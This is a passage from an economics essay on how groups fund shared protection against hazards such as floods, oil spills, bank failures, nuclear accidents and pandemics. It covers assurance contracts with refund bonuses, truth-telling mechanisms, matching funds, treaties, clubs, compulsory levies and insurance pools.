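Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract deals with this pessimism by paying pledgers if the project fails. Suppose an engineering firm offers to build the barrier if all five towns accept a price of 20. If any town refuses, the firm pays 1 million to each town that accepted. A town that accepts therefore gets either 1 million or a barrier worth 33 more than it pays, while a town that refuses gets nothing. Accepting is better whatever the other towns do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

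The bonus can be tiny, and in theory the firm never pays it. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which stops bank runs by promising payments that then become unnecessary. The firm could charge each town almost 53 and keep nearly all the benefit, but he expects competition between firms to push the price down towards cost.

The argument requires every town to value the barrier at more than the town would pay for it. If three of the five are doubters, who value it at 13.3 million, a successful contract would leave each of them 6.7 million worse off. A doubter would accept only to get the bonus, and only if it thought the chance of success was below about 13 per cent. Four towns could accept and collect 1 million each, counting on the last doubter to refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* worried about such pledgers, who might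 even try to sabotage a campaign to get their bonus.

Tabarrok also analysed the case where the firm doesn't know how much each person is willing to pay. If these amounts are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the firm's most profitable contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. This is because the firm asks for a high price and accepts the risk of failure.

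### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

The experiments use a more flexible version, in which people can pledge any amount and receive a bonus in proportion to their pledge if the campaign fails. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested it with students at Purdue University in groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars, worth $6. If it succeeded, each student received between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and only that student knew the exact amount. The group had two minutes to reach the target, could see every pledge as it came in, and always had two projects to choose from.

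| | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed projects | Average bonuses paid per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | none |
| 20% bonus on all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus on first-minute pledges only | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses significantly raised the success rate, and the difference between the two was not significant. When every pledge earned a bonus, students waited, and campaigns typically had ten seconds left when they first came close enough to their target that one student could gain by pledging the rest. When only early pledges earned a bonus, campaigns typically reached that point with about a minute left.

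The early bonus also roughly paid for itself. Cason and colleagues calculated what a fundraiser would have earned if the target had been about 10 per cent above the project's cost. The fundraiser would have averaged 16.4 per project with early bonuses, 15.4 without any and only 3.1 with bonuses on all pledges. In theory no campaign fails, so the fundraiser never pays a bonus, but even with early bonuses a third of the campaigns failed.

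In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019), Cason and Zubrickas likewise found that bonuses raised the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent when people could choose among several projects. They also explain why a bonus can be too large. If a project is worth less to the group than its cost plus the bonuses, contributors do better when it fails. Very high bonuses did lower the success rate in their first experiment, published in 2017.

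In the newest experiment, a project can go ahead only if several owners agree to sell, but those who hold out can earn more. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that, by the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised sales by 35 per cent and nearly doubled the rate at which enough owners agreed.

These results are encouraging, but every project in the 2021 experiment was worth more than it cost, so we can infer little from them about a group that includes sincere doubters. Success rates also fell as the students gained experience. A sponsor also has to risk the bonus money. If four towns had pledged 20 million each towards the barrier and the project had not gone ahead, a 20 per cent bonus would have cost the sponsor 16 million. That risk may have a benefit, because offering a bonus is riskier for a sponsor with a weak project. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok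 and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that contributors can therefore learn something about a project's quality from the offer.

Refunds without a bonus may matter less than the theory implies. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) reports an experiment in which contributions did some good even if the total fell below the threshold. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly.

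### Unequal shares and honest reports

Equal shares fail when two of the five towns are worried and three are doubters. If the worried towns instead pay 32 each and the doubters pay 12 each, the total is exactly 100 and every town gains by its own estimate. But the organiser has to rely on each town to report which kind it is.

If one worried town poses as a doubter, it pays 12 and the other worried town pays 52. The honest town values the barrier at 53.3, slightly more than that, so the towns still build it. If both pose as doubters, the five towns raise only 60 and the project fails. The table shows what a worried town gains, in millions.

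| | The other worried town is honest | The other poses as a doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Town is honest | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Town poses as a doubter | 41.3 | 0 |

A town does better by being honest only if it is at least 94 per cent sure that the other will pose. If neither can commit first, then in the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each poses about 94 per cent of the time and the barrier fails in about 88 per cent of cases. The organiser could remove the temptation to pose by refusing to charge one town for the other's shortfall, since posing would then end the project. This works only if the organiser knows that two towns are worried, and the towns believe that the organiser would abandon a barrier worth 147 million over a gap of 20 million.

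The same temptation undermines Lindahl prices, named after the economist Erik Lindahl. Each party pays its own price per unit of protection, set so that all parties want the same amount. Parties that benefit more pay more, and the payments cover the cost. To set the prices, the organiser must ask each party what an extra unit is worth to it. Samuelson thought it was "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

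In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found schemes under which it is always best for a party to report truthfully. In one version, the towns report their values and build if these add up to at least 100. Each town then pays 100 minus the total that the others reported, or nothing if that total is 100 or more. A town's own report can affect whether the towns build, but not how much it pays if they do. If it exaggerates, it may have to pay more than the barrier is worth to it, and if it understates, it may lose a barrier that it could have had for less than its value.

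This version raises only about 13 million of the 100 million cost. Each worried town pays 6.7 million, because the other towns' reports add up to 93.3 million, and each doubter pays nothing, because the others' reports add up to 133.3 million, which is more than the cost. The scheme is also open to collusion. If both worried towns agree to claim that the barrier is worth 100 million to each of them, nobody pays anything.

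The towns could instead agree to pay 20 each if they build. Any town whose report reverses the decision would also pay a charge equal to the harm this does to the others. Each town still does best by reporting honestly, and in this example the payments cover the cost exactly. But no doubter would agree to pay 20. The method also requires that a party's wealth not affect how much it wants the good, a condition that Tideman (2007), in *Letter Concerning Originality in Mechanism Design Theory*, quotes from a Nobel committee's account of the theory. A town close to bankruptcy would not meet this condition.

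### Why large groups fail

A better-designed scheme cannot avoid this conflict in general. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision on a project that everyone must accept, where only each party knows what the project is worth to it and these values are independent. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows from the start that the project is worthwhile.

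Suppose that towns along a river could build a shared barrier at a cost of 20 million per town. Each town is equally likely to be worried or doubtful, and only that town knows which. A funding scheme must cover its expected cost and leave no town worse off for joining, and a single refusal stops the project. Under the best possible scheme, the barrier gets built 78 per cent of the time with five towns, 53 per cent with 20 and 12 per cent with 100. It would be worth building at least 97 per cent of the time in each case.

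Any town can claim to be a doubter, so the organiser can count on only about 13 million from each. The remaining 7 million per town has to come from towns that admit they are worried. A worried town will pay extra only to the extent that its admission might change the decision, and with 100 towns, one admission rarely does.

Whether voluntary funding can work in a large group depends on how the cost grows with the number of members. Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies when the cost rises in proportion to membership. Xi and Xie (2021) explain in *Strength in Numbers* that the economist Martin Hellwig found the opposite for a project whose cost stays fixed. In their own analysis, the dividing line is a cost that grows with the square root of the group's size, because the most that a voluntary scheme can collect grows at that rate when some members may value the good at next to nothing.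 Four times as many members then bring in only twice as much money. Voluntary funding is therefore more promising for a forecasting model, which costs about the same for 100 towns as for five, than for a dyke, which has to be longer if it protects more towns.

Dominant assurance contracts face the same limit. Under Tabarrok's formula, the organiser's profit grows with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to that number as his paper says. If 100 people value a free good at 50 units in total, the best contract collects only about 2 units on average. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also doubts that the contracts can raise much, because it is hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum.

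Towns that share a river are unlikely to have independent beliefs about it, which might help an organiser. Xi and Xie cite work showing that an organiser who knows exactly how the parties' values are related can use one party's report to check another's, but an organiser would rarely know that much about the towns. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that the chance of provision also approaches zero as the group grows under a scheme meant to be robust to uncertainty about the parties.

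### Matching funds

A sponsor can make contributing more attractive by adding money to each payment. Suppose a town can buy protection in small amounts, and each million spent gives it 0.53 million in benefits. If the sponsor adds 0.88 million for each million the town pays, the town breaks even. A town that expects a flood only once in 100 years would need a match of 6.5 to 1, so the sponsor would pay 87 per cent of the bill.

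Quadratic funding, a more elaborate form of matching, rewards projects that many people support. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in "Liberal Radicalism", which Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* mentions as another approach to public goods. To set a project's total funding, the fund adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If five towns give 4 million each, the project receives (5 × √4)² = 100 million, of which the sponsor pays 80 million. A contributor can exploit this formula by posing as several. One town that gives 4 million gets no match, but if it poses as five towns giving 0.8 million each, its project receives 20 million.

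Matching requires a sponsor, and finding one may be as hard as funding the barrier. The sponsor must also be willing to withhold its money if the towns don't pay. A grant of 40 would cover the shortfall left when both worried towns pretend to be doubters, but if they expect the grant, both have a strong reason to pretend.

More generous matching does not necessarily raise more money. In a field experiment that the economists Dean Karlan and John List published in 2007, an American charity wrote to about 50,000 past donors. An offer to match their gifts raised donations per letter by 19 per cent, but offers of two or three dollars for each dollar given raised no more than an offer of one dollar. Most of these donors gave small sums, and a government or firm might respond more strongly to the size of the match.

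### Treaties that wait for enough members

States often use a version of the assurance contract called a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricts. A state could therefore ratify without fearing that it would bear the cost almost alone.

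A low minimum for participation leaves room for free riders, while a high one lets a few states block the treaty or demand something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by industrial countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

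Members must also believe that the clause will hold. Suppose five equally worried towns can buy protection by the unit, and sign a treaty that takes effect only if all of them join. For every million that each town spends, each gains 1.67 million after its own cost. If one refuses, the treaty lapses and the refuser gains nothing. But the other four would still gain 1.13 million each by going ahead without it, and the refuser would then gain 2.13 million without paying. The towns can foresee this, so the threat to abandon the project is weak. The same reasoning applies to groups of four and three, but not to two towns, which barely gain by cooperating and would get nothing if either left. A treaty that requires everyone to join can therefore still end with only a few towns paying.

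### Clubs that exclude non-payers

Excluding people who refuse to contribute removes the reward for free riding. Tabarrok points out that if people who decline his contract can't use the good, accepting is the best choice no matter how many acceptances the contract requires. Exclusion also reduces the organiser's need to work out what the whole group wants. *Robust Private Supply of a Public Good* (2022) presents a model in which each party's access to an excludable good can depend on that party's report alone, much as in an ordinary sale.

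Excluding a party is wasteful if serving it would cost nothing extra. A town that values forecasts at 2 million will not pay 5 million for a subscription, so it goes without warnings that the forecaster could have sent at no extra cost. Excluding some parties can also endanger the members.

| Measure | What a club can withhold | Effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| River barrier | Nothing | Does not arise |
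| Flood forecasts | The detailed forecast | Members stay safe, but people elsewhere may die |
| Safety inspections | The inspection and its certificate | Insurers and customers can favour members |
| Emergency equipment | The right to use it | An outsider's accident lasts longer and may spread |
| Vaccines and software repairs | The vaccine or the repair | Outsiders go on infecting members |

Clubs are best suited to funding inspections, staff training and certificates, because these benefit a member directly and remain useful even when others lack them. Clubs are a poor way to fund protection against dangers that spread from one party to another, because the danger comes from the parties they leave out. A testing laboratory could charge for tests and certificates while publishing any urgent danger it finds.

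A club can also leave the protection open to all and exclude those who refuse to contribute from something else they want. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions. In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. Members of such a club need something valuable to withhold, and they must be willing to withhold it even when that hurts them too, as trade barriers usually do.

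### Payments that depend on evidence

Under all these schemes, the parties settle now how much they will pay. In *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, the economist Ross McKitrick (2007) suggested making the amount depend on later events, through a carbon tax that would rise and fall with measured temperatures. People who doubt that the climate will warm much should expect the tax to stay low, while people who fear rapid warming should expect it to rise. INET's *Breaking the Climate Change Stalemate* presents this as a policy that both camps could accept without first settling their argument.

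The same idea works with a voluntary promise instead of a compulsory tax. Suppose the towns agree on a warning sign, such as the river passing a marked level at an upstream gauge, and each town thinks the sign is as likely as a flood in any given year. A doubter promises to pay 40 million if the sign appears within ten years. It puts the chance of this at about 10 per cent, so it expects to pay about 4 million. A worried town puts the chance at 63 per cent, so it values the promise at about 25 million. Discounting at 5 per cent a year reduces the doubter's expected payment to 3 million and the promise's value to the worried town to 21 million.

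The two worried towns could pay 50 each to build the barrier at once and divide whatever the three doubters later owe. After discounting, each worried town expects to recover 31, so its expected net cost is 19, instead of 32 under fixed shares. The doubters expect to pay 3 each instead of 12. Every town thinks it will do better because the deal is partly a bet that each side expects to win.

The deal also makes feigning doubt less attractive. A worried town that poses as a doubter has to make the same promise, which it expects to cost 21, slightly more than the 19 it would expect to pay by being honest. A sincere doubter isn't deterred, because it expects the promise to cost little.

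### Disputed signs, late money and default

The parties have to choose a sign that they will still accept when it costs them money. In McKitrick's version, the tax depends on temperatures in the atmosphere above the tropics. Research groups have calculated different trends in such temperatures from much the same satellite data, and have revised their own records. A contract therefore has to name the data, the people who will judge it and the rule for later corrections. The sign must also remain visible if the protection works. Flood damage would be a bad choice, because a successful barrier prevents it.

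For a slowly changing danger, a gauge of this kind may be good enough. In *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*, McKitrick (2011) acknowledges that emissions affect the climate after lags of uncertain length, and derives a formula that approximates the ideal tax from an observable measure. This approach wouldn't work for a danger that gives no warning, because there would be nothing to measure. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes several US carbon tax bills with automatic adjustments meant to make future emissions more certain. Emissions figures can show whether a policy is working, but not how dangerous the emissions are.

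Money that depends on a warning may also come too late. In the deal above, the worried towns pay for construction in advance. If the towns waited for the sign before starting the five years of construction, the worried ones would put the chance of a flood before the barrier was ready at 39 per cent. The worried towns could try to borrow against the promises, but a bank that shared the doubters' view would value the pledges of 120 million at about 9 million.

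The World Bank ran into both problems with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017. Part of the money came from bonds whose buyers would lose their investment if an outbreak met a list of conditions. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. The bonds paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but the conditions were not met until the spring of 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The conditions protected investors against paying for small outbreaks and false alarms, but they also delayed the money.

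Finally, a party may not keep its promise. The economist Robert Murphy argued in *A Critique of Ross McKitrick's Proposal to Tax Temperature* (Consulting by RPM) that such a tax would be hard to calibrate and that nobody could trust politicians to stick to it. McKitrick replied, in Murphy's *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (2010), that Murphy was comparing the proposal with an ideal alternative in which decision-makers have perfect information and no trouble forming a coalition. That is a fair answer about calibration, since every climate policy has to cope with uncertainty, but it does not make politicians more likely to keep their promise.

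Default is an even greater danger with voluntary pledges. A town that intends to break its promise can offer 40 million as easily as 4 million, so a generous pledge proves little unless somebody can enforce it. The doubters could deposit the money with a third party. If the deposit earned 3 per cent a year instead of the 5 per cent available elsewhere, locking up 40 million for ten years would cost the town about 6 million. Its expected cost would rise from 3 to 9 million, still less than the 13 million at which it values the barrier. However, the town would need to have 40 million to deposit.

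## Compulsory levies and insurance pools

A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group, earmarked for a common purpose. If a national government imposes one on the five towns, no town can refuse to join. A town also can't reduce its bill by pretending to have doubts, as long as the charge depends on something the collector can observe, such as the value of the property behind the river wall. The two worried towns then have no reason to hide their views, because a town that did so would still be charged 20 million euros and might miss out on a barrier worth 53.3 million. Mailath and Postlewaite's negative result for large groups no longer applies either, because it depends on each party's right to refuse.

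Even when payment is compulsory, someone must decide whether the barrier is worth building. If the five towns vote and share the cost equally, three doubting towns can outvote the other two and reject a barrier that costs 100 million, even though the five together value it at 147 million. A majority can also approve a barrier that costs more than it is worth. Suppose three towns are worried, two are doubters and the barrier costs 200 million. Each worried town would pay 40 million for something it values at 53.3 million, so the three vote for it, although all five together value it at only 187 million. A national agency could overrule the towns, but its estimate of the hazard rate may be wrong.

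A government that decides to charge for a hazard still has to choose who pays, what the charge is based on, how large the fund should be, whether to collect before or after a disaster, who controls the spending and what happens once the fund is full. These choices differ across four existing systems.

| | Dutch water boards | International oil pollution fund | EU Single Resolution Fund | US Price–Anderson system |
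|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Residents and owners of land and buildings | Companies that receive oil by sea | Banks and some investment firms | Nuclear operators |
| Base | Property and local benefit | Tonnes received | Size, adjusted for risk | Number of reactors |
| Size | €4.6 billion a year | Whatever claims require | At least 1% of protected deposits | About $16 billion of cover |
| Timing | Every year | A small reserve, then bills after a spill | Before a bank fails | Premiums before an accident, bills after it |
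| Who controls spending | Elected boards | Member governments | An EU agency | Insurers, courts and Congress |
| When there is enough | Boards set the rate each year | Contributors get refunds | The levy stops | No bills without an accident |

Only the water boards spend most of their money on preventing harm. The other three mainly pay for harm after it occurs, though how they charge their members can still affect how careful those members are.

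### Charging by stake, by tonne and by risk

High water threatens about ten million people in the Netherlands. The country's 21 water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century, maintain the dykes, drain the land and treat sewage. According to *Waterschapsbelastingen 2026*, a guide from the boards' national association, they will collect €4.6 billion in 2026, including €2.45 billion from a levy for flood defence and water management. A family that owns its home pays €511 on average. Because the boards raise their own taxes, they don't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money.

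The boards borrow for large works and repay the loans from later taxes, so residents pay over the years they benefit. Borrowing also makes the works easier for politicians to approve. A town that borrowed its 20 million at 3 per cent over 30 years would pay about 1 million a year, which a mayor with three years left in office might accept.

National law sets a minimum standard of protection. By 2050, nobody behind the main flood defences should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. When a main dyke needs strengthening to meet the standard, the state generally pays half the cost, all the boards together pay 40 per cent, and the board doing the work pays 10 per cent. That last share gives the board some reason to keep the cost down.

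A board can't measure what protection is worth to each resident, so it uses rough substitutes. Owners of buildings pay about 51 per cent of the levies for water management and roads, households 39 per cent, and owners of farmland and other open land 9 per cent. These substitutes can become less accurate over time. HDSR's *Hoeveel belasting ga ik betalen in 2026?*, a web page from a board in the Utrecht area, explains that home values rose faster than those of business premises. Homeowners therefore paid a growing share, although the board did no more work for them. The board now charges homes and other buildings different rates. Under a national reform, the shares paid by owners of buildings, land and nature reserves now depend on the features of the area and the work it needs, instead of on economic value. A letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch Senate, promises further research on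 whether polluters should pay more.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds use a simpler base. They compensate victims of tanker spills when the damage exceeds what the shipowner has to pay. As IOPC Funds (2025) explain, a company contributes if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year. The main fund sets the rate by dividing the money it needs by the tonnes that all contributors received. For a June 2024 spill from the *Marine Honour*, for example, it has called for £15 million due in March 2026, on top of £30 million a year earlier:

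£15,000,000 / 1,440,562,215 tonnes = £0.0104 per tonne.

Charges for two other spills and for the general reserve bring the total due that month to £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence per tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years owes about £236,000.

For a large spill, the fund bases each company's levy on the oil it received in the year before the spill, so a company can't shrink its bill by importing less afterwards. But the rate doesn't depend on risk, and a company that insists on well-run tankers pays as much per tonne as one that uses the cheapest. The system also relies on governments to report the tonnage, and any oil they leave out raises the rate for everyone else. The IOPC Funds' (2025) record of a November 2025 meeting includes a resolution on overdue reports and unpaid contributions.

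The Single Resolution Fund, which helps authorities restructure failing banks, tries to charge for risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2015) requires each bank's contribution to reflect its risk profile. Let B be a bank's liabilities, excluding its own capital and the deposits that guarantee schemes protect. Let R be its risk multiplier and T the total that banks have to pay in a given year. Leaving aside special rules for some institutions, bank *i* pays

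T × BᵢRᵢ / (sum of BR over all banks).

*Delegated act on ex ante contributions* sets the risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. If two banks at opposite ends of this range shared a bill of €100 million that they would otherwise split equally, the safer one would pay about €35 million and the riskier one €65 million. The narrow range limits how much a wrong risk score can distort a bank's contribution, but it also leaves banks less to gain from being safer.

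Measuring risk is also burdensome. In February 2026 the Commission adopted an amendment that drops one of the risk indicators, because changes in banking law had made it impossible for all banks to supply uniform data for it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2026) explains that the indicator changed contributions by only about 1 to 3 per cent on average. Very small institutions can pay a lump sum instead of a risk-based contribution.

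### How much is enough?

Banks built up the Single Resolution Fund over eight years. They paid €11.3 billion in 2023, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The target is at least 1 per cent of protected deposits in the 21 participating countries. By the end of 2025 the fund held more than €81 billion, above the target, so banks will pay nothing in 2026 for the third year in a row. The board checks the level every year and can resume collection if the fund falls short, according to its *2026 SRF contributions cycle*.

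A target set as a share of deposits is easy to verify, but it has little to do with the size of a possible crisis. Ireland alone put about €64 billion into its banks after 2008. The EU fund does not need to cover all losses because a failed bank's shareholders and creditors must normally absorb losses equal to at least 8 per cent of its liabilities before the fund pays.

Stopping the levy when the fund is full prevents overcharging, but it also lets members take on more risk without paying for it. Between 1996 and 2006, more than 90 per cent of American banks paid no deposit insurance premiums, because the insurance fund was above its legal target and the law barred charging banks that looked sound. New banks joined without contributing, and existing ones could grow without paying more. By the end of 2009, after the financial crisis, the fund was about $21 billion in deficit. Regulators made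 banks pay three years of premiums in advance, about $45 billion, while many of them were still weak. Congress has since raised the minimum target and allowed premiums to continue once the fund exceeds it.

### Billing every reactor operator after an accident

Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators carry two layers of cover for harm to the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures. Each reactor site has $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer comes to about $15 billion, and a court can add a 5 per cent surcharge. If that was not enough, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

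Suppose an accident causes $1.45 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and reactor operators pay the remaining $950 million, at $10 million per reactor. An operator with an excellent safety record pays as much per reactor as the one that had the accident.

The second layer has never had to pay. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, about half of the private insurance available at the time. A much larger accident would exhaust the whole system. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident at 13.5 trillion yen, then nearly $120 billion, or about seven times the American cover. Because the law caps what operators owe, victims or taxpayers bear the risk of losses above the cap, and operators have less reason to prevent them.

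### Before or after the disaster

Towns can pay for repairs after a flood, but they have to pay for a barrier before it. Billing afterwards can therefore fund compensation and emergency help, but it can contribute to prevention only indirectly, by giving parties a future bill to avoid.

Those who doubt that a disaster is near accept a levy more readily if they are billed after the disaster. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a promise to pay 20 million after a flood has an expected cost today of 13.3 million to a town that expects a flood every 10 years, but only 3.3 million to a town that expects one every 100 years. Because the expected cost is so low for the doubtful town, the promise also gives it little incentive to take precautions now.

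Both methods create moral hazard, a tendency to take less care because others will share the loss. With 95 reactors paying equally, the operator of a single reactor bears only about 1 per cent of the second-layer cost of its own accident, though it would also lose its plant. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, which helps explain why the industry has supported INPO for so long. But watching is harder in a larger and more varied group. In most American states, when an insurance company fails, the surviving insurers pay its customers' claims. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith (1997) found that property insurers owned by shareholders held riskier investments after states introduced such schemes. They found no such change in insurers owned by policyholders.

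Pre-funding can reduce moral hazard if a careful member pays less from the start. A flat charge does no better than a bill afterwards.

Pre-funding has a clearer advantage if the disaster also ruins the payers. A company bankrupted by its own accident can't pay a bill that arrives afterward, and the surviving companies may struggle to pay too. After the Fukushima disaster, all of Japan's reactors were offline for almost two years from September 2013. If American regulators reacted the same way, operators would owe up to $158 million per reactor just as they lost their income from selling power. The law limits the payments to about $25 million per reactor a year, which makes bankruptcy less likely but means that a full payment would take more than six years.

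Collecting money in advance ties up capital. Keeping €81 billion in the Single Resolution Fund would cost banks about €2.4 billion a year if they could earn 3 percentage points more on the money than the fund does. Billing afterwards doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because nobody knows the final cost for years. By 2003, oil companies had paid £118 million for the 1999 *Erika* spill, and they got back £51.2 million of it in 2012 and 2014.

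Most of these systems therefore combine the methods. The oil fund pays up to about £4 million of claims per spill from a reserve and bills companies for the rest. The Single Resolution Board can demand extra contributions if its fund runs out. A larger reserve makes sense when money is needed quickly, or when one event could leave many of the payers unable to pay.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can pay for prevention. Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost 50 million. Regular inspections costing 100,000 a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by 250,000 a year. An insurer that covers the whole loss can pay for the inspections, cut the premium and still profit. But if the policy covers only the first 10 million, inspections save the insurer just 50,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to provide them. Insurers therefore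 have weak incentives to prevent losses far above the policy limit, which are often the ones that matter most to the public.

American nuclear premiums show how small the incentive can be. A site pays an average of about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of liability cover. A 20 per cent discount would save it $300,000, while a large reactor sells several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year. Refusing to insure an unsafe plant would be a much stronger threat, because a plant can't legally operate without cover.

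Insurers can also free ride on one another. If one of them pays for research into safer boilers, its competitors' customers benefit too. London's fire insurers overcame this problem in 1833 by jointly funding a fire brigade, which also fought fires in uninsured buildings because flames could spread to insured ones. After a huge warehouse fire in 1861, they told the government that they could no longer maintain the brigade. Parliament created a public brigade and made insurers contribute £35 a year for every £1 million of property they insured in London. Local taxes and the national government covered the rest.

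Some of the best evidence that insurers reduce risk comes from underground fuel tanks. Many American states set up public funds to clean up leaks, and these generally didn't charge owners more for old, leak-prone tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, which pushed owners towards private insurers that did charge more for such tanks. Owners then had a financial reason to close or replace risky tanks before they leaked. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) compared Michigan with other states and estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, or more than 3,000 leaks over eight years.

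Other studies are less encouraging. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that wider car insurance coverage in American states led to more traffic deaths, which suggests that insured drivers took less care. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy liability insurance for company directors, and reported in their 2010 book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* that insurers did little to monitor the companies they insured.

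The difference probably lies in what insurers can observe. They can check a tank's age and construction, and leaks are common enough to show which types fail. They can't easily judge how a board of directors makes decisions, and they have no claims record for setting a premium on a disaster that has never happened. An insurer may then charge everyone about the same, or leave the danger out of the policy.

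### A pandemic fund with too many conditions

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility relied on donors rather than a compulsory levy, but any insurance pool can learn from its payout rules. Its bonds paid late for COVID-19. In July 2017 the facility obtained three years of cover for the world's poorest countries, worth up to $425 million, through the bonds and similar contracts with insurers. The Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) puts the premiums paid to investors at 11.5 per cent for the riskier class of bonds.

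For COVID-19, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions. There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries eligible for World Bank lending. More than one country needed at least 20 deaths. More than 20 per cent of the cases had to be confirmed, at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the start of the outbreak, and cases in eligible countries had to be growing exponentially.

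The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The growth condition was first met on 31 March, but the calculation needed two weeks of data, so confirmation came only on 17 April. Ten days later the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last of the money reached them by the end of September. According to Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds, that total was the most the facility could pay out for a coronavirus. It consisted of 16.67 per cent of the $275 million in the safer class, or $45.84 million, plus all $150 million in the riskier one.

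By the World Bank's account, the donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so poor countries received about 1.8 times what the cover cost. The three years included the worst pandemic in a century, so that return is less impressive than it looks. *Consider inequality* reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions. Anyone designing such a scheme can check its conditions against past disasters in this way before signing the contract.

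Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the growth test lowered premiums by making a payout less likely. It also meant that a slightly different series of reported cases might not have triggered a payment at all. Clarke (2020) accepts in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* that the facility was too slow, but defends arranging money in advance. He would prefer simpler rules that trigger payments sooner and more often, even though this would cost more.

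Paying for some false alarms can be worthwhile. Suppose an early response costs 20 million and would prevent 100 million of damage if the outbreak turned out to be serious. Responding to every alarm would then break even if one in five were real. A fund that waits for certainty avoids paying for the four false alarms, but may act too late to prevent most of the damage from the real outbreak.

The facility also had a cash reserve, which a committee could spend before the insurance conditions were met. The reserve provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, and disbursed the money within days of approval. But the committee's voting members were the three donor countries, so poor countries could not rely on the reserve as they could on a contract. A better design might pay a modest sum automatically at an early sign of an outbreak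 and leave larger payments to a committee. Neither part of the facility could pay for preparedness, or help a neighbouring country before the disease arrived there. The World Bank did not renew the insurance, and closed the facility in April 2021.

### Capture, raids and charges that outlive their purpose

Large payers may use their influence to shift the cost to others or weaken the protection. The oil funds put governments in charge instead of oil companies. IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026) describes an assembly of all member states, which controls the finances, and an elected committee of 15, which approves major settlements. But governments can bargain for their own industries, since no state has to join. When a supplementary fund first collected money, for 2006, Japanese companies had received 31.64 per cent of the oil, but a transitional rule capped their share of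 the cost at 20 per cent, so companies elsewhere paid about 85 per cent more per tonne. The rule lapsed once the fund had grown, so the concession may have been worth making to get the largest payer to join.

Dutch water boards reserve seats for farmers and managers of nature reserves. Businesses also had reserved seats until the 2023 elections, when a new law abolished them and limited farmers to two per board. Payment and control are more separate at the US nuclear regulator. Congress sets its budget, and annual fees on licence holders recover most of what charges for specific services don't cover (Federal Register, 2026). An operator that dislikes an inspection can't respond by withholding money from the regulator, though the industry can still lobby Congress.

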